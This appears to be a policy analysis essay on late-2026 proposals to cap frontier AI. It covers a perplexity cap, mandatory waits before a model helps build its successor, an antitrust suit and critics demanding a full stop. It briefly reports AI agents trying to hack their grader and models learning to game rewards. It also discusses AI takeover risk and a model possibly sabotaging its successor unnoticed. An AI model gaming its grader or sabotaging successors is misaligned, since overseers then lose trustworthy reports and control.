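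Earlier proposals mostly limited computing power, which is easier for outsiders to check because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. But companies keep learning to do more with the same chips. In Patel and Han's small experiments, better data and better methods together made training about 44 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, if the two gains multiply. A company under a fixed computing limit could have kept improving its models throughout that period. A perplexity limit would have prevented this, because the loss falls whether the company buys more chips or uses them better. Tenobrus, of METR, made this point when praising OpenAI for publishing its data, and said that perplexity might not be exactly the right measure but was much better than computing power alone.

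### What a cap would miss

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December that each company tests its models on its own code, so their losses aren't comparable. A loss of 0.70 at OpenAI might correspond to 0.60 or 0.80 at Anthropic. An outside evaluator could probably fix this by testing every company's models on the same secret collection of text, and Ivanov has already shown how to correct for different tokenizers.

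Kaplan's second objection is harder to answer. A cap on loss doesn't restrict post-training, so he expects companies that can't improve their base models to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

If Ivanov's result for open-weight models also holds for OpenAI and Anthropic, their models would still improve at least about 52% as fast under a cap as without one. The best models gained 11.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. At 52% of that pace, the same gain would have taken more than 15 months.

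OpenAI's history appears to be even stronger evidence against the proposal. A cap at GPT-4o's level in May 2024 would have prevented very little of the 26-point rise in the company's best index score by December 2025.

But 2024 and 2025 were probably unusual, because the companies had only just discovered how much they could gain from reasoning. If the base model stays the same for years, post-training may run into diminishing returns, and a cap would then slow progress by more than Ivanov estimates. Or companies might move all their researchers and chips to post-training, and progress would slow by less than he estimates. Ivanov's data can't settle this because the companies he studied were free to improve both base models and post-training, and he warns that a cap might change the trend. He also says that halving the rate of progress is better than doing nothing, and may even be the right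 amount.

A company could also cheat by making its model look worse. Ivanov's silliest example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. Whenever the correct token contains a Z, the model gives it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could otherwise be as capable as its makers like. A subtler method is to mix a little random noise into every prediction. If 10% of each prediction is noise spread over the whole vocabulary, the loss rises by as much as 0.105, which is 70% of the difference in loss between GPT-4 and the model that began producing major results in mathematics. The company could remove the noise before using the model.

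Anyone who could inspect the model would catch this trick quickly, which is a good reason to have inspectors. The Rupture Brief found no mention of outside checks in either of the two OpenAI essays on limits. Kaplan does mention outside checks, and suggests placing evaluators inside the companies.

### Altman's reasons for a cap

On 30 November, the day before he went on stage in Las Vegas, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that keeping people in control was both "the reason to keep building AI" and the reason to limit superintelligence. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes their two rules, which are "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and a requirement that companies demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each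 threshold.

Altman explained his call for limits in the a16z interview released on 6 December, where he said that "we are on the eve of the singularity". He said that as models get much smarter than people, it becomes hard to have strong intuitions about what they can do or how quickly. He thinks society will eventually want a cap so that people can still understand what is going on and predict the future well. His last point was that "things that we can't understand may also be harder for us to control".

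The word "may" is fair. Nobody has read the 250,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but people can trust it because a small program checked every step. If all of a superintelligence's work could be checked this way, people could safely use results they didn't understand. No such program exists for a business plan or a new law, so someone has to understand the proposal well enough to judge whether it would be good for people. Altman's argument therefore holds for most of the decisions that matter.

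He was most worried about recursive self-improvement. According to Sanders, he said his confidence that companies could start the full version of it without harm to people was "not super-high". He described himself as a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who had not found this an easy position to take. (The worry itself isn't new, since his 2015 essay was mainly a warning.)

Altman doesn't think the cap has to last forever, because he expects people to get smarter. In 凤凰网's translation, he says machines could explain things to people more clearly, or biological discoveries and devices connected to the brain could improve human minds directly. He cares about the gap between people and models, so if people improve, the models can too.

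The first route could start immediately, but a model's explanations are only as trustworthy as the model itself, and the cap exists because people aren't sure they can trust it. A brain implant that makes healthy adults much cleverer would need years of trials, while new models arrive every few months. For the next decade or so, a cap relative to human intelligence would in practice be fixed, and companies would be under heavy pressure to raise it.

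### Waiting before building the next model

Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a few hours before OpenAI's. It outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with "employee-like access", a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for slowing the most advanced models. He said governments could slow these models by restricting the computing power available for AI research or by blocking new models whose safeguards hadn't kept up. He prefers the second option because it rewards companies for building safer technology, and he suggested that a federal centre for superintelligence standards could decide when a pause was needed, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

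Under the speed limit, a company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version.

A fixed wait matters more as the cycle gets shorter. The table shows how many fewer generations of models a company could produce in a year with the wait.

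| Time needed to build each new model | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 7% fewer | 33% fewer |
| One month | 32% fewer | 75% fewer |
| One week | 67% fewer | 93% fewer |

The rule would hardly slow a company working at today's pace but would sharply slow an intelligence explosion. These figures are upper limits, though, because they assume that all work stops during the wait. The company's staff and older models would still be working.

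Two days later, Dwarkesh Patel proposed an amendment. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), he argued that no company should use a model to build its successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days. A company could still keep a model private if it didn't use the model to build a successor. The public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to speed up their own work.

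Patel mainly argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to trust with designing the next one. He compares withholding a model from the public but using it for that work to leaving a pit bull at home with the baby because it isn't safe in the park. He also thinks companies will increasingly keep their best models to themselves, since a public release takes a lot of work that doesn't help their own research.

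The comparison is imperfect because a model could be safe with a few hundred trusted employees but unsafe with a billion strangers. One danger of a public release is that someone will trick the model into helping with a biological weapon, which OpenAI's researchers presumably aren't trying to do. Patel's argument about monitoring is stronger, because a company that can't catch its model helping a criminal probably can't catch it sabotaging its successor either.

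Altman's a16z hosts asked him about a release-first proposal that they credited to "Dario", at least in the Chinese translation. It was almost certainly Dwarkesh Patel's, since Patel presented the release condition as an addition to Dario Amodei's plan and the two first names are easy to confuse. Altman agreed with the goal but wasn't sure about the method. He thought letting people use and test models would help with the risks of self-improvement, but that shared limits on how fast and how far companies go mattered more. He said he was open to better ideas.

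### The White House accord and the antitrust suit

The companies have already made one agreement with the government, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to establishing standards and best practices to make their systems safer, according to a summary quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase. Amodei says the accord also "advocated" steps similar to his embedded evaluators. These commitments are loose enough that a company could keep all of them and still train the most powerful model it can afford, so a cap would need a further agreement.

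That would be legally awkward, because American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). If companies hold back better models together, they harm customers as a cartel does, by charging the same price for worse products.

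Public essays are rather weak evidence of a conspiracy. Companies often say similar things because they face the same problem, and a court would want proof that they had agreed to something. Altman endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, which doesn't look good, but endorsing an essay isn't a promise to withhold a product. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) covers METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace, which doesn't help the plaintiffs either.

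A signed perplexity cap would be much better evidence for them. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The cleanest solution is a law, because companies that obey the same law haven't made a deal with each other. A law would also bind companies that never wanted to slow down.

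Other critics suspect more ordinary self-interest. Gold accepts that Amodei is sincere but asked him to support a law that would go against Anthropic's financial interests. It would require companies to publish the weights of every model they sell, so that anyone could run it. This would certainly reduce their profits and probably make them less willing to spend billions on the next model. But it's a strange remedy for dangerous AI, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can often remove its safeguards.

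Some evidence suggests that OpenAI is willing to accept setbacks for the sake of caution. It published its losses, which showed competitors where it stood, and METR confirmed that this had a real downside. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders can verify the disclosure, but they mostly have to take the company's word about the pause.

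### Critics who want more

In *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, concluded that the two rules in OpenAI's essay were a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That's harsh but understandable, because an "evolving" limit with no number attached can always be loosened.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is appalled by the 14-day wait. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control. On that assumption, Amodei is offering humanity six 14-day waits, or 84 extra days. Häggström compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the new essay amounts to slowing down to 85 km/h, and he wants Amodei to stop the car.

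Häggström supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position under which a company would stop even if its competitors carried on. Amodei and Pachocki both reject this. Amodei thinks stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026), Pachocki said in an interview published on 7 December that any company slowing down alone risked handing control of the technology to whoever didn't. He also said that the companies genuinely wanted to slow down.

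If that is true, an agreement should be possible, and each company is using the others as its excuse for not stopping. Häggström answers that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever everyone else does. The disagreement is partly about morality and partly about what would happen if one company stopped, which nobody has tested. If OpenAI stopped tomorrow, governments might panic and stop the rest, or Anthropic and Google might hire its researchers.

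Paul Christiano helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback. In November he warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

If Christiano is right about the cause, a cap on perplexity alone might slow the models' progress while giving them more practice at the behaviour he fears. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hack their grader. The training that rewards high scores comes after pretraining, and Kaplan expects companies to expand it under a cap. Companies would also need to limit reinforcement learning, or at least monitor it closely, and no simple number like perplexity exists for that.

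### Whether the optimism and the warnings fit together

On 30 November, Altman published an essay asking for limits on superintelligence. On 1 December, he told an audience of customers that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing known. The two claims don't contradict each other, though they look hypocritical together. Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has reason to be both excited and afraid, and would have little reason to propose a cap if they thought progress was about to stall.

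The claims could still conflict in practice. If the next models really are smarter than any person, they already exceed some possible limits. Altman hasn't said how large a gap he would accept, so it is unclear whether his proposed rule would allow the models he was promoting. Deutscher reports that OpenAI had recently delayed work on its next flagship to improve safety, much as Anthropic had put off pretraining its own by at least six weeks. OpenAI's delayed model may well be the one Altman praised in Las Vegas.

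The forecast about speed is harder to reconcile with the essay. In Las Vegas, Altman said that progress would accelerate again in 2027. The day before, he had written in the essay that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. If companies took that seriously, progress in 2027 would depend on how the safety work went. A customer deciding what to buy for 2027 would want to know about that condition, but the published accounts of Altman's answer don't include it.
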